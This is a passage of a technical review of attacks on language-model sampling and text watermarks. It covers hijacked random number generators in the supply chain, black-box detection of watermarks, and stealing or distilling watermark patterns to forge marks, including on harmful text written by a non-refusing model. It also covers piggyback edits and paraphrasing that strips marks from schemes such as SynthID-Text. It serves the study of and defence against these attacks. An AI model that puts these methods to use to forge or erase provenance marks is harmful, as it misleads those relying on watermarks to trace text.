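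These are reasonable choices for ordinary sampling, where developers want speed and the ability to repeat an experiment exactly by reusing its seed. For uses that need secrecy, PyTorch announced an add-on in 2020 that encrypts the counter with full AES under a random 128-bit key and runs on both CPUs and GPUs. Predicting its output would require breaking AES or learning the key.

### A small change to the noise

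Dahiya and colleagues studied what happens when someone alters a generator inside machine learning software. Their target was randomised smoothing, a method for measuring how far one can change a picture before an image classifier changes its answer. The software adds random noise to the picture thousands of times and counts the classifier's answers. If *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B that of the runner-up, the safe distance is

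*R* = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *R* is about 0.32. If altered noise moves the measured probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, *R* rises to 0.58, although the classifier is no more reliable than before.

The formula is valid only if the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, which is derived from the linear congruential generator. Their most effective version changed only the bit in each 64-bit number that sets the sign of the noise, so that the noise was never negative. They tested this on 500 small photographs and compared the safe distances with and without the modification wherever the classifier's answer stayed the same. The distance more than doubled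 for 18 per cent of these pictures and shrank for 24 per cent. In the worst case, it was 81 times too large. At twice the true distance, an attacker has about a 53 per cent chance of finding a change that fools the classifier, according to earlier work they cite.

They report that NIST's standard suite of 15 randomness tests, with its default settings, did not catch the tampering. That result must depend on how much output is tested. If one bit in 64 is always zero, a million bits contain about 492,000 ones instead of 500,000, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 500. Counting the ones would therefore expose the change. However, no feasible test would expose a generator that runs AES under a key known to the attacker, who could predict all of its output.

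### Forcing a model's words

You et al. applied the idea of a compromised generator to text. Their attacker uses the software supply chain, slipping malicious code into a library that the provider installs. They cite the backdoor discovered in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 as a precedent. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights and doesn't change them. But the malicious code has to run inside the program that generates the text, where it reads the model's probabilities at every step and controls the numbers that the sampler receives. In the weather sentence, the attacker could choose between "grey" and "overcast" by setting *u*.

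The attack produced exactly the intended tokens in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The trials covered 20 prompts and nine combinations of sampling settings. In the two failures, an intended token had a probability below one in ten million, which was too small for the number format to represent reliably. The attack also succeeded in all 720 trials on four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions or to reason. You and colleagues conclude that such training offers no protection, because it changes only the probabilities and the attack happens after the model computes them.

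That conclusion is right, but the attack's success is unsurprising. Code that knows the token probabilities and controls the sampler's random numbers can choose the token regardless of which generator the provider installed. With the same access, an attacker could also overwrite the token or the whole response. The attack doesn't depend on the weakness of the Mersenne Twister, because the malicious code replaces the generator's numbers and doesn't need to predict them. The experiments therefore concern software integrity and give no evidence that anyone can predict a chatbot's random numbers from outside.

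Predicting the random numbers from outside would also be harder than the website example suggests. An observer who sees "grey" learns only that *u* was at most 0.6, while the reconstruction of the Mersenne Twister starts from the exact value of every output. In their experiments, You and colleagues read the generator's state from the computer's memory.

They also describe the attack as undetectable to anyone who monitors the model's weights, its probabilities or its perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to the model), but they report no test of such monitoring. The claim is doubtful for perplexity, because forcing words that the model considers improbable makes a text more surprising. A check of the weights would indeed miss the attack, so providers who verify only the weights need to verify the sampling code too.

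### What a quantum device adds

As a defence, You and colleagues propose a hardware card that produces random numbers by measuring quantum fluctuations in light. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the card and in none of the 100 trials with it. The card raised the median time per token by only 0.6 per cent, although the slowest 5 per cent of tokens took considerably longer.

They considered using a cryptographically secure generator instead. They concede that it would stop an attacker from predicting numbers but not from replacing the generator, because a compromised module returns whatever the attacker wants. The same is true of the quantum card, because the program has to fetch the card's numbers through software, and an attacker who controls that software can ignore them.

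In the version that they tested, the card had produced 50 million numbers in advance, and the program read them from a 400-megabyte file on an ordinary disk while the model ran. The 100 trials show that the original malicious code fails once the program gets its numbers by another route, but they did not include an attacker who had also tampered with that route. You and colleagues also prove that the defence works against unlimited computing power, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the next number. This assumption is plausible for a fresh measurement, but not for a number in a file that the attacker's code can read.

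You et al. add that users can keep checking the card's output with NIST's statistical tests. But the altered generator built by Dahiya et al. passed these tests, which cannot detect whether someone else knows the numbers.

The card's remaining benefit is a separate trust boundary. If the sampler received its numbers directly from the card and nobody could tamper with them on the way, an attacker would have to compromise the card or its driver, which is harder than altering a library. An isolated chip that runs AES with a secret key would provide the same separation. Quantum measurement would also remove the need to assume that AES is secure, but an attacker who can already run code inside the program doesn't need to break AES.

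### The same idea applied to watermarks

You, He and colleagues (2026), in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, extended the attack to watermarked text. The attacker wants a provider's model to use certain words, such as brand names, more often while the text still carries the provider's watermark. They claim that the attack works without the watermark key, strengthens the watermark, and evades statistical tests of the text.

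The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three watermarks, including the green list, on three prompts about finance with 2,000 tokens of output each. In the main test, which used Qwen2-7B-Instruct and green lists, the target words normally made up 22 per cent of the text. The attacker raised their share to 59 per cent without the key and to 62 per cent with it. The watermark's z-score rose from 22.99 to 26.29 without the key and to 55.61 with it. Six tests for unusual text, which measured such things as perplexity and repetition, found nothing unusual.

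Besides compromising the random number generator, the published algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the target words, by ten in the main setting, before the sampler draws a token. The target words would therefore become more common even if the generator were not compromised. The attack is "blind" only in that the attacker lacks the watermark key, since the malicious code still has to read and change the model's probabilities.

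The reported numbers also conflict. For an attacker who has the key, You and colleagues give a z-score 2.42 times the normal one. In their account of the six tests, the same settings produce only a 1.17-fold increase, so it is unclear whether the stronger result passed the tests. Without the key, the watermark keeps 12.5 per cent of its strength according to the text but 114 per cent according to a table. These conflicts affect the central claim that the attack can strengthen the watermark without raising alarms.

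The theoretical argument by You and colleagues doesn't explain the stronger watermark either. They argue that the attacker's words are unrelated to the green list, so about half of them should be green, but this gives no reason for the z-score to rise when the attacker lacks the key. Repetition might be the cause, since Fernandez and colleagues showed that repeated phrases distort z-scores, and a text that draws more than half its tokens from a fixed list is likely to be repetitive. You and colleagues also didn't ask human readers whether such a text seemed normal.

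The paper again recommends a quantum generator, but tests it only against the attacker who has the watermark key. It reports a z-score of 21.65 and a green share of 46 per cent for this test. These figures can't both be right, because the green list held half the vocabulary, and any green share below 50 per cent gives a negative z-score. The paper's explanation is that the attacker can no longer match the target words to the green list. But the green list depends on the key and the preceding tokens, so someone who has the key can compute it regardless of how the sampler gets its random numbers. If the provider instead used quantum numbers to create the green lists, the detector could not recompute them and so could not find the watermark.

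Even if all the figures were correct, the detector would not have made a mistake, because the provider's own system did produce the text. Soundness concerns text written independently of the key, and unforgeability concerns text that is far from everything the system wrote, so neither guarantees that the system was running the software its provider intended. A valid watermark gives a regulator or customer evidence of where a text came from, but not that the model's developers would endorse its content.

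### What a pseudorandom function can and cannot fix

A watermark based on AES or another sound pseudorandom function does not have the Mersenne Twister's weakness. Even if an attacker learned the function's exact outputs for a million contexts, by definition no efficient method could use them to predict the output for a new context noticeably better than guessing. Ordinary users learn far less because they see only the chosen words, although they can still notice the bias in repeated contexts.

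The definition assumes that the provider has drawn the key at random. If the key came from a process like Debian's, with 32,768 possible results, an attacker could find it by trying them all. This is fairly easy to avoid, because a watermark needs only one short random key and modern operating systems offer a cryptographically secure generator seeded from physical sources.

Replacing the function is harder to prevent. Malicious code in the program that computes the function can read the key or substitute a different function undetected. Providers can reduce this risk by running only software with a valid digital signature, but You and colleagues point out that a signature doesn't help if the malicious code was already there when the developer signed the software.

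A keyed function makes tampering easier to detect afterwards. Under Aaronson's rule, the key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities determine the next token. A provider can therefore rerun a sample of responses on a separate, trusted machine and should get the same words, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. This check is impossible with fresh quantum random numbers unless the provider has kept a trustworthy record of them, because repeating the measurement won't reliably give the same numbers.

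## Learning the key's pattern from watermarked text and forging the mark

An attacker can forge many watermarks without finding the key or breaking the pseudorandom function, because a fixed key favours the same tokens whenever a context recurs. Suppose "overcast" is green and "grey" is red after "today was cold and". A green list with δ = 2 then raises the share of such sentences that the model completes with "overcast" from 40 to 83 per cent. Anyone who collects enough of these sentences can notice the difference, even if the provider computes the lists with AES.

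The colours after one seed context don't help predict those after another, so the attacker has to learn the preferences one context at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a seed context of one token, there are only 50,000 lists, and common words such as "the" and "and" seed a large share of the lists that matter. With a seed context of four tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned of this kind of attack in 2023, when they introduced green lists. A longer seed context makes the attack harder but also makes the watermark easier to remove.

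### Finding out that a watermark exists

The least an attacker can learn is whether a model has a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for this that require only sending prompts and reading the answers.

Their test for green lists repeatedly prompts the model to end a sentence with one of four fruits, varying the tokens just before the choice and, separately, the beginning of the sentence. A model without a watermark may prefer some fruits, but the last few tokens should have little effect on that preference. A green list depends on those tokens and not on the beginning, so changing them shifts a watermarked model's choices in the same way however the sentence starts.

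The test for Kuditipudi and colleagues' secret list counts repeated responses to a prompt, because the list's length limits how many different responses the prompt can get. With 256 entries, 1,000 requests would produce only about 251 different responses on average. With 2,048 entries, they would produce about 791, whereas an ordinary model should give 1,000 different responses to an open-ended prompt. A third test, for watermarks that switch off when a context has occurred before, compares the model's choices with the watermark on and off.

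Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the average cost of testing, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to be below $3 for green lists, 30 cents for secret lists and 10 cents for the third type. In trials on seven open models, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model had the type of watermark that the test targets. The designers of the last two types had tried to preserve the model's probabilities, but this did not hide the watermarks, because a provider uses only one key at a time.

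The tests found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. This doesn't rule one out, because a provider could have used a different design, and Gloaguen and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee that the tests detect even the designs they target. The results are too old to apply to today's services, and Anthropic has since described a watermark for Claude.

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), from the same ETH Zurich group, found no reliable sign of Google's watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API. This fits Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website add it. The app is unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts, so they ran SynthID-Text on a model of their own. The green-list test consistently detected the watermark there, with p-values near zero, because SynthID-Text's tournament, like a green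 list, favours the same tokens after the same context. But the tester has to estimate the length of the seed context correctly, because an overestimate triggers the masking of repeated contexts, which leaves the answers without a watermark.

### Stealing the preferences of a green list

To forge a watermark, an attacker needs to know which tokens it favours. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this step by comparing how often each token follows a context in watermarked text and in ordinary text. In the weather sentence, "overcast" appears about twice as often as in ordinary text, so it is probably green. The attacker then runs a separate open model and raises the scores of tokens that seem to be green, much as the provider does with the real list. After learning the preferences, the attacker can forge more texts without querying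 the provider again.

Their main target was SelfHash, a variant of green lists that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended in later work. Its input is the three preceding tokens and the candidate token, but it uses only the token with the smallest hash value to represent the group. At most one of the three preceding tokens therefore affects any result, so the attacker can pool observations from many contexts that share that token. Pooling weakens the protection the scheme should have gained from the rarity of most three-token contexts, which makes them hard to compare reliably. Without it, average success fell from around 80 per cent to below 50 per cent.

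The attacker in these experiments knew the scheme and its parameters but had neither the key nor access to the detector. The targets were two Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker collected 30,000 responses, though about 10,000 gave almost the same success. The same 30,000 queries to ChatGPT would have cost $42 at January 2024 prices. A forgery counted as successful only if a detector set to one false positive in 1,000 identified it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated its quality at 6.5 or more out of 10. With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, 80 to 86 per cent of the forgeries of SelfHash succeeded. A variant that adds up the hash values of all three preceding tokens was harder to forge, with 54 to 77 per cent succeeding.

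The attack worked equally well for harmful requests, although the larger Llama model refused all of them. The attacker learned the preferences from harmless responses and used Mistral-7B, which refused only 4 per cent of the requests, to write the harmful text. A provider therefore can't rely on its own model's refusals to prevent its watermark from appearing on harmful text.

### Applying the attack to SynthID-Text

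In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev tried the same attack on SynthID-Text. They watermarked Llama2-7B with the default settings from the paper by Dathathri and colleagues, then trained the attacker on its 800-token responses to 30,000 prompts from C4, a large collection of web text. Mistral-7B then wrote forgeries of about 450 tokens in response to creative writing prompts. They again measured success as the share of texts that GPT-4 rated as high quality and that passed the detector, here the weighted mean, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

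SynthID-Text can be viewed as a green list with several additions, so researchers added these one by one to see which made forgery harder. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against the older green lists. Lengthening the seed context to SynthID-Text's four tokens reduced this to 15 per cent. Adding the tournament cut it to 9 per cent, probably because the attack relies on every green token getting the same bonus, while the tournament boosts tokens by different amounts. Masking repeated contexts reduced it to 4 per cent by leaving less watermark in the collected text to learn from.

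Tripling the number of queries to 90,000 raised the attack's success rate from 4 to 15 per cent. Those queries would have cost about $126 at the ChatGPT prices of early 2024, so the protection was weaker than the drop from 80 to 4 per cent suggests. The detector flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary texts as watermarked, and an attacker who can make unlimited forgeries does not need most of them to work. The trained Bayesian detector reduced the success rate of the larger attack to 5 per cent, because it learns to recognise the watermarked model's style as well as the watermark, and the attacker's text comes from another model. But a provider who uses this detector no longer has an exact false positive rate.

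Jovanović and colleagues did not adapt the attack to tournaments, so a determined attacker might do better than they did. They also used a small local model that answered unlimited prompts, whereas a live service can restrict suspicious accounts or change its key. Their results support the narrower conclusion that, with the same effort, SynthID-Text is considerably harder to forge than earlier green lists. In the same tests, it was also easier to remove by paraphrasing.

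### Traces in forged text

Forgeries that pass the detector can still differ statistically from genuine output. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev applied a test from the group's earlier paper, *Discovering Clues of Spoofed LM Watermarks*, to 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. Its measured false alarm rate matched the prediction, and it was very likely to recognise forgeries given enough text.

The traces probably arise because an attacker who learns from examples knows which words the watermark favors well after common phrases but hardly at all after rare ones. The provider's software has the key, so it applies the watermark equally well after both.

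A provider could use this test to dispute an accusation that its model had written a series of harmful articles. The test is less useful for a single short message, because its power depends on the total length of the text. The SynthID-Text experiment covered only forgeries by stealing. It did not show whether other methods leave similar traces, or whether an attacker who knows about the test could avoid leaving them.

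### Training a model to imitate the watermark

An attacker can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In 2023, Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark itself. The attacker doesn't have to identify the green tokens, because the model learns the preference for them along with the style and vocabulary of its training texts.

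*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the effect. The researchers trained a small model on watermarked text and compared its scores for each token before and after training. Averaging the differences over many contexts cancels much of what the model learned about particular subjects and leaves the watermark's consistent bias. They then added a magnified copy of this bias to the scores of a model that had not been trained on that text. The attacker needs a large sample of the victim's responses, 10,000 in the experiments, but not the victim's probabilities, its key or the name of its watermarking scheme.

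An and colleagues tested the method on SynthID-Text, using Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters as victims. For creative writing, 80 per cent of forgeries of the larger model passed a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000. For the smaller model, the paper gives 87 per cent in one place and 81 per cent in another. These rates are far higher than those from the stealing attack, although they did not set a minimum quality for the forged texts.

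For book reports, the same method almost completely failed. Only 8 per cent of the forgeries of the larger model passed, and 1 per cent of those of the smaller one, compared with 2 and 3 per cent of texts from models without a watermark. These results contradict An and colleagues' conclusion that their method has a universal ability to imitate artificial biases. The attack's success also depends on how similar the models are. When the victim was GPT-OSS-20B or Phi-4, which belong to other model families, 35 to 42 per cent of forgeries passed. Attackers who want to imitate a commercial chatbot would normally be in this position, because they can't download a smaller model from the same family.

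*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of examples to 100. Each example pairs an ordinary text with a watermarked paraphrase of it. The attacker's model learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and is rewarded for choosing tokens that seem more typical of the watermarked versions while keeping the meaning of the original. The reward is larger where several words would fit and close to zero where only one would, because the watermark can't affect the choice there.

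The attackers targeted Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and had no access to its detector. An attack succeeded if the detector flagged the paraphrase and the paraphrase scored high enough on an automatic measure of how close its meaning was to the original. Against a distortion-free scheme called PF, an attacking model with 4 billion parameters succeeded with 62 per cent of 400 texts, while plain distillation, as used by Gu and colleagues, reached 6 per cent with 10,000 examples. Against four green-list schemes, the new method reached 52 to 58 per cent with the same attacking model, but distillation was almost as good against two of them. Huang and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text.

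The 62 per cent success rate against PF fell to 25 per cent when the number of examples was doubled to 200, and a larger attacking model with 8 billion parameters reached only 30 per cent in the standard set-up. A model trained on text from a green-list scheme called SWEET passed the PF detector 47 per cent of the time without having seen any PF text. It can't have learned the key's pattern from text that the key never influenced. Either the two implementations shared some of their random numbers, or the PF detector was reacting to something else, such as repetition. In both cases the PF figures would overstate how well the attack learns a watermark from examples.

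### When the attacker doesn't know the settings

The original stealing attack assumes that the attacker knows how many preceding tokens the watermark uses and how it combines them. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its attacker considers every combination of the last three tokens, which gives eight possible rules, and at each step follows the one that seems to fit the collected text best. The attacker learned from 10,000 texts generated by OPT-2.7B or Llama3-8B and forged 200-token passages with Qwen2.5-7B.

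The detection threshold allowed one false positive per 100 ordinary texts, ten times as many as in the ETH study. At that threshold, 36 to 48 per cent of the new attack's forgeries of a green-list watermark passed, compared with 6 to 19 per cent for the original stealing attack under the same conditions. For SynthID-Text, 4 to 13 per cent of the new attack's forgeries passed, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the original.

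Zhang and colleagues also measured how much forgery depends on knowing the rule for a green list. When the attacker used the right rule, a forgery scored higher than an ordinary text about 99 per cent of the time. When the attacker had to choose among the eight rules, this fell to between 86 and 91 per cent for seed contexts of one to three tokens. With four tokens, one more than the attack considered, it was 61 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is good evidence that longer seed contexts defend against forgery, and it helps to explain why SynthID-Text held up better.

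These comparisons also found much lower success rates than the original result of over 80 per cent. An and colleagues found that the 2024 stealing attack passed 4 to 28 per cent of the time against green lists at one false positive in 1,000. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on four green-list settings with 100 texts each, and 0 to 1 per cent passed. The original experiments weren't necessarily wrong, since the studies used different models, text lengths and watermark strengths, but 80 per cent is not a general estimate of the forgery risk for green lists.

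They also don't show that green lists are safe. In the same test by Li and colleagues, texts from a newer method called De-Mark passed the detector 98 to 100 per cent of the time, though only 47 to 64 per cent both passed and met a minimum standard of quality set by an automatic judge. De-Mark sends the victim model prompts designed to reveal its preferences, and the version Li and colleagues describe also reads the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

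In all these forgery experiments, the researchers ran the models themselves, and none had more than 20 billion parameters. An attacker targeting a live chatbot might not know the watermarking scheme, and would have to collect text through a service that can limit queries and rotate keys. The experiments show that text watermarked with a fixed key reveals which tokens the watermark favors, and that an attacker can use this to forge the mark, but they don't measure how many responses an attacker would need to do so against a current commercial model.

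### Estimating a secret list of numbers

A watermark based on a secret list uses truly random numbers instead of a pseudorandom function, but the provider reuses them in every response, and each use reveals a little about them. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, and the watermark picks "grey" if the hidden number *u* is at most 0.6 and "overcast" otherwise. If the text has "overcast", *u* must be above 0.6. If the provider later uses the same number to choose between two other words, and the text has the first, which had a probability of 0.7, then *u* is at most 0.7. Further responses narrow the range until the attacker knows *u* almost exactly.

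Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, turned these limits into an optimisation problem that allows for responses starting at an unknown place in the list and can ignore a certain number of corrupted samples. They tested it on OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022. Strings made with the estimated numbers reached a p-value below 0.05 after about 20 symbols, the same as strings made with the real list. When they corrupted 5 per cent of the samples, strings made with the estimated numbers needed more than 45 symbols.

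The experiment is far from forging readable text. Reynolds and colleagues divided the vocabulary into two sets and recorded only which set each choice came from, so the output was a string of zeros and ones. The attacker knew the two sets and the model's probabilities, and the starting place moved by only two entries. The most effective version of the scheme has a separate number for every token at each place in the list, which would give the attacker far more to estimate. But the principle is sound, and the experiment shows that even perfectly random numbers do not stay secret if a provider keeps reusing them.

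### Changing a few words of a genuine response

The easiest forgery doesn't require learning the key's pattern. An attacker asks the model for harmless text, changes a few words to make it harmful, and publishes it with the watermark largely intact. Huang and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing and attribute it to earlier work by Pang and colleagues. *DualGuard* (2025) gives an example where someone inserts malicious content into a response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the green-list detector still attributes the whole text to the model.

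Suppose a chatbot writes 200 tokens of medical advice, 130 of them green, and someone replaces one token to change a dose from 10 to 50 milligrams. If the seed context is one token long, the edit can affect the colour of the new token and the one after it. Even if both turn from green to red, the z-score falls only from about 4.2 to 4.0, because the detector gives the dose the same weight as every other token.

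A better detector of the same kind would not help, because a robust detector must flag lightly edited text. The altered advice also does not violate unforgeability as Lin and colleagues define it, since it stays close to a genuine response. The company would still consider it a forgery, because it makes the company appear to have recommended a dangerous dose.

The attacker is limited because the model has to write most of the text and may refuse to write anything close to the harmful version. Within those limits, the method works against any robust watermark, even one with a perfect key and an undetectable pattern. *DualGuard* proposes a second signal to help distinguish harmful content that the model wrote from content that someone added later. A digital signature on the exact text would reveal any change. A robust watermark alone can show that most of a passage probably came from a model,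 but an investigator would need the original response to find out whether the model wrote a particular word.

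## Removing the mark by rewriting

Rewording a whole page of medical advice usually removes much of its watermark, whereas changing one dose leaves nearly all of it in place. Rewording replaces many of the tokens that the provider's key helped to select, so the detector may find too little of the pattern to flag the text. The person doing this doesn't need the key, access to the detector or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

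### How much one edit spoils

Replacing a token destroys that token's score, because the replacement was chosen without the key. The replacement also enters the seed context of the tokens after it, so the detector computes the wrong random numbers for those tokens even though they haven't changed.

Suppose someone replaces "cold" in "The weather today was cold and overcast all morning". With a seed context of one token, the detector uses "cold" to score "and", so the change randomizes both the replacement's own score and the score of "and". With a context of four tokens, it also randomizes the scores of "overcast", "all" and "morning", five in all. In general, one replacement randomizes *h* + 1 scores when the context has *h* tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, about half of the affected tokens will still be green.

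If someone replaces a share *e* of the tokens at random, a score survives only if its token and all *h* tokens in the seed context are unchanged. The probability of this is (1 − *e*)^(*h* + 1). When *e* is 20 per cent, 64 per cent of the scores survive with a one-token context, but only 33 per cent with a four-token context. For a text of 200 tokens with 150 green ones, the average z-score would fall from 7.1 to about 4.5 with the short context and 2.3 with the long one. A detector with a threshold of 4 would usually detect the watermark with the short context and miss it with the long one.

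Longer texts partly make up for this, because the z-score grows with the square root of the length. With 800 tokens and the same proportion of edits, the second z-score would be about 4.6. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that detection after machine paraphrasing improved as the texts got longer.

Paraphrasing damages a watermark much more than random token replacement does, since it can reorder words and rebuild whole sentences. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) found that, for texts watermarked with a green list at δ = 2, the detector caught 92 per cent after 10 per cent of the tokens were randomly replaced, and 62 per cent after 30 per cent were replaced. It caught 1.4 per cent after paraphrasing by DIPPER, a model trained to evade text detectors. Tests with random edits, such as those by Kuditipudi and colleagues,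 are therefore a poor guide to how well a watermark will survive rewriting.

*EntroBench* (2026) found that common ways of using a model's text can also substantially weaken the watermark, even when no one intends to evade detection. So the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that anyone tried to hide its origin.

### Easier to forge or easier to erase

A provider can limit the damage from edits by using a shorter seed context, or none. The Unigram scheme uses the same green list for every token, so replacing one token affects only that token's score. But an attacker then has only one list to learn, and every watermarked text reveals more of it. With a four-token seed context, the same context rarely recurs, so each text reveals little about any one list.

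Other designs combine the key with the text's meaning, which rewording should barely change. SIR selects the green list based on the meaning of the preceding text. SemStamp makes the model regenerate each sentence until its meaning falls in a region that the key allows. However, similar meanings recur, so attackers can learn these preferences too.

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, measured both weaknesses in nine schemes. They assume that an attacker reads the published design and chooses the attack that the scheme resists less, so they judge each scheme by the worse of two figures. One is the share of forged 200-token texts that the detector accepts when it is set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary texts. For this figure, they used the most successful of up to three forgery methods, which learned from 200 to 12,000 watermarked texts.

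The other figure measures removal. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked text a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The share of the signal that an edit erases is

1 − (AUROC after the edit − 0.5) / (AUROC before the edit − 0.5).

For example, if paraphrasing lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.7, it has erased 60 per cent of the signal. The table gives the results for seven of the schemes on OPT-1.3B, including KeyedLex, which Carmona and colleagues designed.

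| Scheme | What selects the favoured tokens or sentences | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased | Worse figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The key alone | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Green list, short context | Key and previous token | 94% | 37% | 94% |
| Green list, long context | Key and previous four tokens | 5% | 93% | 93% |
| SynthID-Text | Key and previous tokens | 6% | 66% | 66% |
| SIR | Key and meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 25% | 87% |
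| SemStamp | Key and meaning of the sentence | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| KeyedLex | Key and grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% | 53% |

The two green lists show the trade-off most clearly. Lengthening the context from one token to four cut successful forgeries from 94 to 5 per cent, no higher than the rate for ordinary text, but raised the share of the signal erased from 37 to 93 per cent. SemStamp was vulnerable to both forgery and erasure. Removing all punctuation erased its mark completely, but few people would want to use the resulting text.

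KeyedLex sorts sentences into four groups by their grammar, measured as the shares of nouns, verbs and other word classes. "The teacher read a book" and "The driver bought a car" have the same mix, so they belong to the same group. Each group has its own secret green list, and the model writes each sentence using the list for the previous sentence's group. The detector scores each sentence against all four lists and uses the previous sentence's grammar only as a hint. It then leaves out the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of sentences, because an editor may have rewritten them.

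Trying every list mattered more than the grammar. Without the grammatical hint, the watermark kept 57 per cent of its signal after paraphrasing by DIPPER, compared with 62 per cent for the full design. Trying every list does not work when the green list changes with every word, because a single word is too little evidence of which list was active. Grammar helped more against an attacker who repeatedly rewords the previous sentence to average out the lists. The detector caught 59 per cent of those texts when grammar selected the list, but only 27 per cent when the sentence's words did.

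KeyedLex has the best overall score but may not be the best choice for every provider. The score is somewhat arbitrary because it takes the larger of a forgery rate and a loss of AUROC, which are different quantities. Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging, because it creates false evidence against a provider or a person. By that standard, SynthID-Text would be safer, since it accepted 6 per cent of forgeries, compared with 33 per cent for KeyedLex. On a second model, Mistral-7B, KeyedLex accepted 56 per cent. It also missed about one in eight of its own unedited texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while SynthID-Text missed none.

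The trade-off also assumes that the person paraphrasing has not studied the watermark. Someone who has learned a green list can use it to avoid green tokens as well as to favour them. *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (2024) tested a paraphraser of this kind on Unigram and SIR, which researchers had thought robust. In the ETH Zurich experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, first learning which tokens the watermark favours raised the removal rate from 2 to 90 per cent for one older green-list scheme and from 26 to 85 per cent for another. A short context therefore protects much better against casual rewriting than against an attacker who has studied the watermark.

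### Why two studies of SynthID-Text disagree

Attackers needed no preparation to remove the SynthID-Text watermark. Jovanović and colleagues used DIPPER to paraphrase watermarked texts of about 1,000 tokens, and over 90 per cent of the attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if an automatic measure rated the paraphrase good and the detector, set to one false positive in 1,000, no longer flagged it. The researchers attribute the largest part of this weakness to the four-token context.

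Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, reported far lower success rates. They attacked texts from 100 writing prompts in nine ways, including substituting synonyms, deleting words, translating the text into another language and back, and rewriting it with two paraphrasing models. The most successful attack on SynthID-Text used a paraphraser called Pegasus and had a success rate of 14 per cent.

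Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the average g-value fell below 0.5. Ordinary text in their experiment averaged 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.009 and a median of 0.500. About half of all unwatermarked texts would therefore count as still watermarked, and an attack that erased every trace of the watermark would succeed only about half the time. No provider could use this threshold for detection, because it would flag about half of all human writing.

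If the scores of ordinary text follow a bell curve, a rough calculation puts the threshold for a false positive rate of one in 1,000 at about 0.529. Watermarked texts averaged 0.563 before the attacks, but between 0.510 and 0.527 after six of the nine. A realistic detector would therefore have missed many or most of the texts from those six attacks.

Text quality explains some of the remaining difference. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score to 0.510 but raised grammatical errors from about 2 to 24 per text. Ng and colleagues reported such damage separately and did not count it against an attack. Several methods that would evade a realistic detector would therefore fail the ETH study's quality requirement.

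Pegasus wrote almost error-free text, but its average score was 0.538, still above the realistic threshold. Its scores also varied four times as much as those of ordinary text, perhaps because it shortened some texts or left parts of them unchanged. The results therefore depend on the paraphraser as well as the metric. However, *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) found that both Pegasus and DIPPER substantially reduced the detection of SynthID-Text, so the 14 per cent is not good evidence that the watermark survives paraphrasing.

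The AUROC can mislead in the opposite direction because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a large share of human writing. In the comparison by Carmona and colleagues, SynthID-Text kept 34 per cent of its signal, but that might be of little use at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

Several other studies support the ETH result. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites the WaterPark benchmark, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent. One pass through ChatGPT brought detection of every scheme in that benchmark below 30 per cent. *VOW* (2026) found that no scheme it evaluated remained reliably detectable after rewriting by a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also reduced detection of *VOW*'s own watermark to below 10 per cent, whatever the length of the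 seed context.

Tamim and Khan report that, in their own experiment, paraphrasing removed the SynthID-Text watermark in 58 of 59 cases. This is weak evidence about removal, because the detector had recognised only 6 of the 30 original texts before paraphrasing, and the 59 cases are repeated paraphrases of those six. The result is more useful as a warning about setting up a detector badly or relying on one that someone else has set up.

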